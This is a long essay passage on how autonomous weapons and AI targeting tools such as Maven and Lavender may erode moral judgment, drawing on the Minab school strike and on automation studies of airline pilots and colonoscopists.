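In a July statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force says the uncrewed jets "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". In the same statement, General Dale White says the test helps to show that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

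Both statements can be true if the pilot decides to attack and the software does the rest. But how much he decides depends on the parameters, which the statement does not define. He might tap one aircraft on his tablet and order the uncrewed jet to shoot it down. Or he might tell the jet to attack any hostile aircraft that crosses a certain line in the next ten minutes. In the second case the software would pick the target, perhaps while he was looking at something else. The Air Force calls the jet semi-autonomous, but in that case it probably would not count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

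Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, describe the same difficulty at sea in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. The clearest case is a guided torpedo, which only carries out a decision people made when they launched it. The case is less clear for a mine that waits for the sound of a certain kind of ship, and less clear still for an uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classes as a threat. They find no clear boundary between carrying out a human's moral decision and making one, and leave the distinction to expert judgment.

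An uncrewed jet could also make restraint easier. If an unidentified aircraft that may be an airliner is approaching, a pilot on his own might have to shoot early or risk his life by going closer to look. A pilot with a CCA could send it to look instead and accept that he might lose it. He would still need the patience to do this, and an air force that did not punish him for losing an expensive machine.

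### What the trials measured

Jensen told the panel that managing other aircraft while flying one's own puts a "quite high" mental burden on a pilot, though he expects better software to reduce it. He is more credible in admitting this drawback because he is promoting the programme. In *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, Hodges describes an earlier test in which an F-16 pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two drones. She says the flight reduced pilots' workload but gives no measurements.

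Helfrich said that pilots trying out the tablet at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small thing the jet did. After they had watched the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broader orders, like plays in American football. He took the change as a sign of growing trust.

The pilots may have been right to ask for less. If the software has done a task 300 times without failing, a pilot can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions. But a 1% failure rate would still mean 100 failures in 10,000 tasks. A pilot also learns little from 300 easy runs about how the software would handle a rare hard case, such as an airliner that has strayed off its route. If no simulation included such a case, the pilots stopped looking before they knew how the software would handle it.

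The software may also change after a pilot has learned to trust it. Helfrich said that a jet had recently switched from one company's mission software to another's mid-flight. This lets an air force replace bad software quickly. But Wood and Rebera compared a good operator to a handler who gets to know an animal, and what a pilot has learned about one program may not apply to its replacement.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has studied trust through its Air Combat Evolution programme. The programme's stated aim was to increase trust in combat autonomy by having people and machines dogfight together, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). In 2020, software beat an expert human pilot in the programme's preliminary trials. The programme later put software in control of a modified F-16, with a human pilot in the cockpit for safety. Breaking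 Defense (2024) reported that officials called the results impressive but withheld the software's record of wins and losses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much trust the software deserved.

In the DARPA-funded study *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell gave participants other combat tasks to do during air combat manoeuvres. A system that helped direct their attention improved their performance, raised their trust and lowered their workload. This is better evidence than a press release, because the researchers compared the same kind of work with and without the system. But the rise in trust does not show that the pilots' trust was better calibrated, because more trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the software too little before.

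In at least one DARPA test, a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites this as an example of troops' reluctance to trust AI. The incident also shows that a pilot whose own life is at stake watches closely and feels free to object. When the software flies an uncrewed jet, its mistakes may kill only strangers, so the pilot has to watch as closely out of concern for them as he did out of fear for himself.

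### The Air Force's decision-aid experiments

The Air Force also studied battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces in a fight, in a 2025 series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, software recommended which weapon to use against a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Major General Robert Claude gave The War Zone a more modest figure of ten options from the software to three from the human team. Some of the software's options would not have worked, such as an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day.

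Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A battle manager would need almost 17 hours to check 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each. In practice he would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine which solutions he considered.

In the third experiment, people and software each produced complete plans of action. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best software against typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which the software had handled poorly in the second experiment, so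 staff added its effects by hand.

Henley reports that the battle managers' trust grew as they used the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began as a sceptic and came to see some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Her trust seems well judged, because she could say what the software was good for and where it fell short. But she could judge the plans because she already knew how to make one. A tactically valid plan can still kill too many civilians, and the published results do not include how often anyone rejected a plan for that reason.

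None of these trials shows whether a pilot would catch a wrongful attack. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the software's proposals, including some that are tactically sound but morally wrong, and counting how many the pilots stop while also flying.

### Debriefing a machine

Fighter pilots do much of their learning in debriefs after they land. Jensen described how crews look a wingman in the eye, ask why he did something at a particular moment, and keep asking until they find the mistake in what he saw, decided or did. They cannot question a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) this way. At early demonstrations, engineers searched the code for answers, and Jensen quickly concluded that this would never work in a pilots' debrief.

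MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building a tool called ARCADE to solve this problem. It takes in the plan and the flight data, and pilots can question it as though the jet's pilot were in the room. The team delivered a prototype to Jensen's unit in early July. The team acknowledges that tools of this kind can produce made-up answers, and that commercial language models do not use language the way Air Force pilots do.

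ARCADE could give pilots the feedback that the soldier at the fence lacks. A pilot might learn that the jet had misread a radar contact, and that his own tablet had shown a warning for eight seconds before the jet fired. But ARCADE uses data to reconstruct why the jet acted as it did, and its explanation could be fluent but wrong. A wingman can also make excuses, but colleagues who have known him for years may notice.

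The laboratory says the tool is meant to explain why a mission went as it did and to improve tactics, and does not mention moral questions. The tool could still help with them, because many begin with facts. Suppose a CCA destroys a radar truck beside a road and the blast hits a passing bus. ARCADE might show when the bus came into view and whether the pilot could have called off the missile. Its data could not settle whether the truck was worth the risk to the passengers, or whether he would have looked longer if he had been flying the jet himself. An experienced pilot would have to ask those questions. The data also might not show who was on the bus, so somebody would have to find out and tell him.

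Jensen hopes that pilots will one day report a fault after a flight and have corrected software by the next morning. This would improve the jets, but debriefs could end up teaching pilots less. If the software fires too soon and the pilot fails to stop it, an update corrects only the software's error. Brigadier General David Epperson, who also spoke on the panel, wanted debriefs to examine the human side just as critically. He had tactics in mind, but the same scrutiny would suit moral mistakes.

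The Air Force says it will pay a company the full licence fee only if its software meets operators' needs and reflects their comments. This gives pilots influence over the design, and a pilot who cares about civilians could use it to demand a clearer picture of who is near a target. But pilots with too much to do may complain about every request for approval, and a company that wants its full fee will have reason to remove those requests.

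### Designs for sharing moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues offer patterns for dividing work between people and machines so that people make all the moral decisions. They think supervisory control alone will not achieve this with advanced AI, because it leaves a person with the dull job of catching the machine's failures. In their main example, a surveillance drone flies low over an area where there may be civilians, and someone has to weigh a thorough search against the civilians' privacy. That person can take over when civilians appear, or decide before the flight that the drone must stay high above them. Each pattern would give a pilot directing a CCA a different kind of practice.

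| Pattern | How a pilot might use it | Moral practice he gets |
|---|---|---|
| The person takes over when a moral question arises | The jet patrols alone until he notices an airliner near its target | Real decisions, if he notices in time |
| The person decides in advance | Before take-off, he forbids attacks near a civilian air route | Careful thought, but about situations he can foresee |
| The person decides in advance and again at the last moment | He sets the same limit and also approves each shot | Both kinds, at the cost of more work |
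| The machine recognises a moral question and hands it over | The jet warns him that a civilian aircraft may be close | Decisions, but less practice in noticing |

A pilot cannot take over from an uncrewed aircraft well when he is busy. If it refers a decision to him while he is dodging a missile, he cannot properly make it, yet the record will show that he was in control. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person in this position becomes a scapegoat for bad design.

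Deciding in advance suits fighter pilots better, since they already plan missions together. During planning, an experienced pilot can ask a younger one what he would do if an airliner strayed off its route, and they can argue about it for an hour. In the air, the younger pilot may have neither the time nor someone skilled to learn from. But the further ahead people decide, the less they know about the situation, so Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving room to adjust them at the last minute.

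They tried out part of their approach with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a simulated search for explosion victims with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several soldiers said human control mattered but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions. Participants also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. An early trial with eight people is limited evidence, but pilots will probably have both complaints, because they will be busier than the soldiers were and a CCA may be far away.

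The patterns also depend on distinguishing moral tasks from other tasks, which is hard. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including safety and privacy, and treat moving around as a task machines can do alone. Yet a combat jet's choice of route can determine which village its wreckage falls on. If every such choice is moral, the jet can hardly do anything by itself, but if only some are, somebody has to decide which ones, and the pilot may never learn that a choice was made for him.

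### When the managers have never flown

The Air Force has named its future CCA units "autonomous fighter squadrons", but in February Jensen said it had not decided whether to staff them from existing specialties or create a new one. Jensen flew Reapers, and the colleague who started the unit with him flew F-35s, so both had learned to make decisions about force before they began to supervise software.

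Jensen said his unit treats the mission software much like a student pilot. It must first stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then move on to harder tasks. The goal is software as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot. The comparison depends on an instructor who knows what good flying looks like, and a squadron whose members had only ever managed uncrewed jets would have no instructor who had flown.

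Some of the skills the next generation would miss, such as landing a fighter by hand in a crosswind, may not affect how well they decide whom to attack. But flying also teaches pilots what other pilots do. Suppose an aircraft with a dead radio and no identification signal is descending towards a friendly base. Someone who has flown home with broken equipment might recognise a comrade in trouble where someone who knows aircraft only as symbols on a tablet might see a target that has failed to identify itself. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in much this position.

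People who manage uncrewed aircraft could learn about cases such as a silent aircraft or a stray airliner without years in a cockpit. Even today's fighter pilots learn much of their judgment in training, since a pilot may finish a career without ever firing at a crewed aircraft. A simulator can present these cases every day, which ordinary flying cannot. Vallor doubts that simulators convey enough of the gravity of war, but an experienced pilot can use one to make a trainee decide before he sees the software's answer, and then correct him. This works only while the Air Force still has experienced pilots to do the training.

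Air forces may be tempted to skip this training. Jensen listed as one of the jets' advantages that they need no proficiency training, but the people who direct them will need it. Asked whether the tablet needed a training course, his unit replied that it should be as easy to use as a smartphone. If the designers succeed, a recruit could learn in an afternoon how to order an attack, years before he is fit to judge it.

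Before it settles on a career field, the Air Force could give former fighter pilots, former Reaper crews and recruits with no flying experience the same simulated missions, and count how often each group stopped a wrongful attack and how often it stopped a justified one. It could then test the recruits again after two or three years of directing CCAs to see whether the work had taught them anything.

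## Targeting cells and engineers: where moral judgment has moved

A pilot who orders an uncrewed jet to attack relies on software that other people wrote and limits they set before the pilot took off. Staff who plan air strikes depend on such people even more. They work in targeting cells, which are groups of analysts, lawyers and officers who find, check and approve targets. Software now does much of the finding. If soldiers are losing practice in moral judgment, some of that practice may have passed to the engineers and analysts who influence the choice of targets before an officer sees them.

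### One warehouse on the Maven screen

The best-known targeting software is the American Project Maven, which began in 2017 by scanning drone video. The Army later tried it on satellite images. The EurAsian Times' *Tracking America* reports that in one exercise a corps searched 7,200 square kilometres for simulated targets. Project Maven's successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran in 2026, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

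Maven combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that Maven can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

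Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse at the edge of a town, with a long covered lorry parked outside. Recognition software learns from pictures that people have labelled. If the labellers marked every long covered lorry near a base as a missile carrier, the software will label this one the same way, even if it is carrying irrigation pipes. So whoever wrote the labelling guide decided, perhaps years before the war, what the software would treat as a threat.

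The program then searches for other information about the warehouse. An old database entry lists it as a barracks, while a report from last month mentions a wedding there. An engineer has chosen which databases the program can read, and an analyst has to decide which of the two records to trust. If a language model's summary leaves out the wedding, the analyst may not know that the records conflict.

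Next, somebody has to decide how confident the software must be that a building is military before selecting it. If it scores 10,000 buildings, 500 of them military, a strict threshold might select 300, of which 30 are civilian. A looser one might select 600, of which 180 are civilian. The overall share of mistakes rises from 10% to 30%, but half of the 300 added buildings are civilian. An officer who asks for more targets has accepted more civilian buildings in exchange for more military ones, although an engineer can make the same exchange by changing one number.

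The program also ranks what it has found. A staff officer may say that air defences matter most, but an engineer turns that priority into a formula. Vallor describes an algorithm from West Point that ranked mid-level lieutenants in a terrorist network as more valuable targets than its top commanders. Such a ranking affects who dies first, and if the staff have time to examine only 50 of the 600 buildings, it also largely determines which mistakes they can catch.

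Finally, lawyers and officers review the warehouse, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. More senior officers have already decided who may approve what, such as how many civilian deaths a colonel may accept without asking a general. A colonel who approves the strike still makes a moral decision, and she may have to weigh the value of hitting the lorry against the risk to the families next door. But she relies on information that other people have assembled, and she may not know what they left out.

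She may also have little time. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because many people worked at once and had chosen many of the targets long before. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, still calls the time for review "exceedingly small" in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He adds that a design flaw can do outsized damage because the software combines so much of the intelligence. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

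### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine alleged that Israel's army had made choices like these about people in Gaza. Its investigation relied on six anonymous intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that scored people by how likely they were to be militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. As Keating recounts, the magazine reported that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" even though the system was wrong in as many as 10% of cases.

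The army denied this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since an army can require an independent examination that a tired officer then completes in 20 seconds. But the rule alone does not show that officers followed it, and too few officers have testified to establish how long a typical review took. Neither side has published records that would settle the matter.

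If the officers were right, the check they described could have caught few of Lavender's mistakes. For example, if Lavender wrongly marked 100 people and 95 of them were men, checking each target's sex would have caught only five of the mistakes. A former member of the data science team told the magazine that the data used to train Lavender had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If so, the person who put those workers in the training data had more influence over what happened to a civil defence worker than the officer who approved the attack.

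### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. AP (2026) found that even the number of munitions that hit the school was still unknown four months later.

The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. A wall cut it off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times cites. The school had its own website, and satellite images showed separate entrances and a playground.

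An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database, which dated from the 1980s and still relied heavily on manual entries. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that officials had believed the building was an arms depot.

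A preliminary military inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike, according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its full findings by late November. President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think American forces were responsible.

AI's role is disputed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list. They say that the base would have been a "deliberate target", which analysts select well in advance, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg's account of the unpublished inquiry lists old intelligence, hurried targeting and heavy reliance on AI among the failures, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes'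 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus offers his belief, not a finding, that a human made the final call.

Both accounts can be true. Maven could have recommended the school because people had left it in a database as a military building, in which case the software passed on their error. AI might have contributed more by speeding up targeting. Without Maven, the United States might have attacked fewer places that day, and a reviewer with an extra hour might have noticed the playground. But a simple automated internet search might also have found the school. The published evidence does not show which of these would have happened.

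It is clearer that several people had some chance to prevent the deaths. The analyst who noticed the school did what a good analyst should, and it would be harsh to demand more without knowing whether the analyst realised the note would go no further. The people who designed the tool had a duty to make clear to users that such notes would go no further, and the officials responsible for the databases had a duty to connect them. In 2020, an official watchdog had pointed out long-standing problems in the database system.

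Commanders could also order target vetting, an optional step in American rules in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it for the school. The earlier decision to make vetting optional was itself a moral one, though it probably looked procedural.

### The Chinese ship

Software appears to have contributed more directly to a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, which nearly led American forces to board it. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) says an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo.

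CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is still unclear whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real document.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford University researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from or to warn colleagues about uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. The virtue analysts most need here is an old one, honesty, especially the willingness to say "a chatbot told me this, and I have not confirmed it". Saying so doesn't require anyone to be in danger, but it can take some courage, because the analyst may look less competent than a colleague with a definite answer.

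### British plans for faster targeting

Britain is building its own targeting network, a "Digital Targeting Web" that its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised by 2027 at a cost of about £1 billion. The network is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, so a sensor on a ship might find a target that an army headquarters approves and an aircraft attacks. Since 2022, government policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout the life of an AI-enabled weapon, which includes the people who design and test it as well as the soldier who uses it. Like the American standard of "appropriate" judgment, the policy does not specify how much a person must decide at each stage.

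Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the British plans, and warns that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. This failure directly affects whether British staff can learn to judge well. If a network speeds up a hundred strikes and nobody counts the civilians killed, the staff will know they became faster but not whether they became more careless.

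### Whether judgment in a database is still judgment

The warehouse example gives some support to the claim that moral judgment has moved rather than disappeared. An engineer who sets a threshold is deciding how many mistakes to accept, and an analyst who distrusts an old entry is protecting whoever now lives at that address. Both may also have more time to think than a soldier does.

Vallor considers whether armed forces could make up for soldiers' lost moral skills by developing those skills in software engineers. She asks what work would give engineers the necessary practice, which they could not get from reading alone. In a 2009 plan, the US Air Force already expected skills to move from combat operations to "technology development offices". Vallor points out that it did not explain where anyone would learn the moral part of those skills.

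She also wonders whether officers who rely on targeting algorithms will become technical specialists, trusted only to pass the algorithms' decisions down the chain of command intact. This underrates technical work. At Minab, an accurate record would probably have saved more than a hundred children, and keeping one would have taken patience and concern for strangers as well as technical skill. A clerk who corrects an address because a family may live there is acting on a moral reason, even if the task looks like data entry.

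Hovd is less worried, and thinks it is "largely ethically unproblematic" for technology and institutional structures to hold moral knowledge that professionals once carried in their heads, because armed forces exist to protect a common good. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. An army's rules, records and divided roles might extend its members' moral thinking in a similar way.

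This is plausible for some kinds of knowledge. A list of hospitals that pilots must not bomb is better than any pilot's memory, and it remains after the pilot retires. But a written record helps only if people consult it. American intelligence had a note about the school in 2019, but it didn't reach the people who needed it seven years later. Hovd could fairly reply that this supports his own view that the real danger is an institution losing moral knowledge. Politics can cause that loss as well as technology. NPR reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, soon after taking office, drastically reduced a Pentagon office that Congress had created to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

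Institutions also need people who care what the records are for. Aristotle held that a virtuous person chooses a good act for its own sake, which a database can't do. It can store the fact that a building is a school, but a person has to want to find that out. Hovd's account is compatible with this, since he follows Thomas Aquinas in holding that people who carry out orders need practical wisdom, as do those who give them, because both have to consider whether their actions serve the common good. The same should apply to an engineer whose customer asks for a looser threshold.

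Another problem with saying that virtue has moved is that the same change can be a loss for the soldiers who used to exercise it. Hovd recalls that Harry Braverman, who wrote the classic account of deskilling, thought knowledge in factories passed from craftsmen to managers and engineers rather than vanishing, while the workers lost control of what they made. Similarly, an engineer's careful thought about the threshold does not make the soldier at the fence any better at judging a stranger, and the engineer is not there when the man with empty hands appears.

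### What the work teaches engineers and analysts

The five conditions under which a role is likely to teach moral skill help show what engineers and analysts could learn from these decisions.

| Condition | Engineer who sets the threshold | Analyst who checks the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent real decisions | Few, but each affects thousands of targets | Many, each about a particular place |
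| Time and authority | Months, but the customer sets the requirements | Perhaps years in peacetime and minutes in war, and a commander has the final say |
| Feedback | Learns whether the program works, but seldom who died | Sees whether the building fell, but may not learn who was inside |
| Skilled people to learn from | Many good programmers, few people who have made decisions about force | Experienced analysts, if the service has kept them |
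| Felt moral stakes | Sees an error rate | Sees the playground, from above |

The analyst's work comes closer to meeting the conditions. Someone who has watched a town for years will notice when a wall goes up, and the 2019 note suggests that at least one analyst had learned to look for signs of civilian life. But in wartime the same person may have to examine buildings too quickly to get to know them.

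The supply of experienced colleagues is also uncertain. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. This is close to the loss Vallor feared, but automation did not cause it, since the armed forces had let the expertise decline before they bought software that needed experts to check it.

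Engineers have more time, but their decisions rarely look like moral ones. Suppose a team adds a warning for any target whose latest image is more than five years old. If 5% of 13,000 targets trigger it, and each takes an hour to check, staff will need 650 hours. A commander in a hurry might ask the team to raise the limit to eight years. That would save most of the work, but it would also remove the warning for a building like the Minab school, whose image was reportedly seven years old. An engineer who sees only a complaint about too many warnings may agree without realising that the change could lead to a strike on a school.

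Engineers also tend to build what customers request. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent such harm, and so do not get them. An engineer can still propose such a feature, or refuse to remove one, but may lose a contract or a job. Doing either takes the kind of moral courage that soldiers need to stop a weapon, though engineers are less likely to be in physical danger.

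After Minab, Palantir adapted Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Keating. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes could prevent another strike based on an old record, and they support Hovd's view that moral knowledge can be built into a system's design. But an analyst who simply waits for the new check to finish will learn little from them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. They are more likely to learn this if they examine some targets before seeing the software's conclusion.

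Feedback is the condition that both jobs meet least well. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. An armed force could require investigations of a sample of strikes, including apparently successful ones, and send the findings to the analyst who checked the target and the engineer who set the threshold. It could also post engineers to a targeting cell for several months, so that they would see a commander struggle to decide whether to strike a warehouse with families next door. These measures would partly answer Vallor's question. They would be difficult in practice because much of the information is secret, and an engineer may have left for another company by the time anyone finds out who was inside a building that was hit.

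## Airline pilots and doctors: skills lost and gained under automation

Nobody has measured soldiers' moral judgment before and after they began supervising autonomous weapons. The closest measurements come from airline pilots and doctors, who also work with machines that are usually right. Some of them did worse when the machine was off, others did as well as before, and a few seem to have learned from the machine.

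### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

An airliner can fly most of its route by itself. The pilots enter the route into a flight management computer before departure. In flight, the computer tracks the aircraft's position and directs the autopilot to each point on the route. The autopilot moves the controls, and the pilots supervise.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a NASA simulator with parts of this automation removed. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer.

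The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. Yet when all 16 flew an arrival without either, they left the assigned course only once in 48 assignments. They had more trouble abandoning a landing and climbing away. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

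The pilots' mental skills had declined more. When they had to navigate without the computer, only one finished without a significant error. Seven were wrong about where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud, then failed to begin descending to it. The pilots could still work the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

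Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments and disabled the warnings that would normally report a fault. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences between pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had let their skills fade because they stopped following the flight whenever the computer was in control. That is plausible, but an inattentive pilot might have made the same errors before ever using a flight management computer. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the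 evidence that they once navigated well is their memory of thorough training.

In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues tested the same pilots twice, once after training them to proficiency and again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. They had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot can still follow what the computer does.

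### Air France Flight 447 and the rules on manual practice

In their hardest test, Casner and colleagues blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, meaning that the wings were about to stop producing enough lift. Half of them set off the warning four times or more.

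Much the same failure had already caused the crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

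French investigators found that the co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they may have lacked the skill from the start rather than lost it to automation. If so, airlines would need to teach it from the beginning, because refresher sessions are meant to restore skills that pilots once had.

Since 2019, US rules have required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand during a departure, during an arrival, and when the airspeed readings fail. The Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged manual flying on passenger flights since 2013. Casner said pilots lose the skill if they don't use it. After the 747 study, Inside Science reported that some airlines were encouraging pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally.

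It is unclear how well such practice works. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably does too little to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, because the display still shows him what to do. The soldier at the fence would get the same limited practice if the army let her fire the weapon herself but left the software's boxes on her screen.

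Rehearsing emergencies did not clearly help either. Seven of the pilots said their airlines' refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training covers a few familiar failures and may not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. With 16 pilots, the study could have detected only a large benefit, and it predates the 2019 rules.

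### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark a suspicious spot on the video, much as the weapon's software draws a box around a man at the fence. The doctor then decides whether the spot is a growth.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. After the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, they switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

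Before the centres had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After the AI was introduced, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations performed without it, or 22.4%. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be slight or large. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI prompts become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without them. Critics of autonomous weapons fear something similar for soldiers. But the suggestion about doctors is a conjecture based on other research, since the study measured what the doctors found and not how motivated or responsible they were. An eye-tracking experiment they cite gives the conjecture some support, because doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy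 when AI was helping.

### Lost skill, changed habits or a busier clinic

The doctors' workload increased at almost the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time.

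The study's figures partly support this objection. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real and the AI was helping, something else must have lowered the detection rate. That may have been a loss of skill, but also the busier schedule or a different mix of patients.

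Luck may also have played a part. The centre that began with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, of 12.1 points. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, regardless of its equipment. But detection fell at all four centres, which is harder to explain by luck. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. If they were missing more growths, the additional ones were probably less dangerous, though advanced adenomas were too rare to be sure.

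Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who can still recognise an adenoma but no longer searches for one has become less diligent, not less skilled. The researchers did not know how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to separate these explanations. Shorter inspections would point to less effort, while seeing less in the same amount of time would point to weaker perception.

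In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably, as skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

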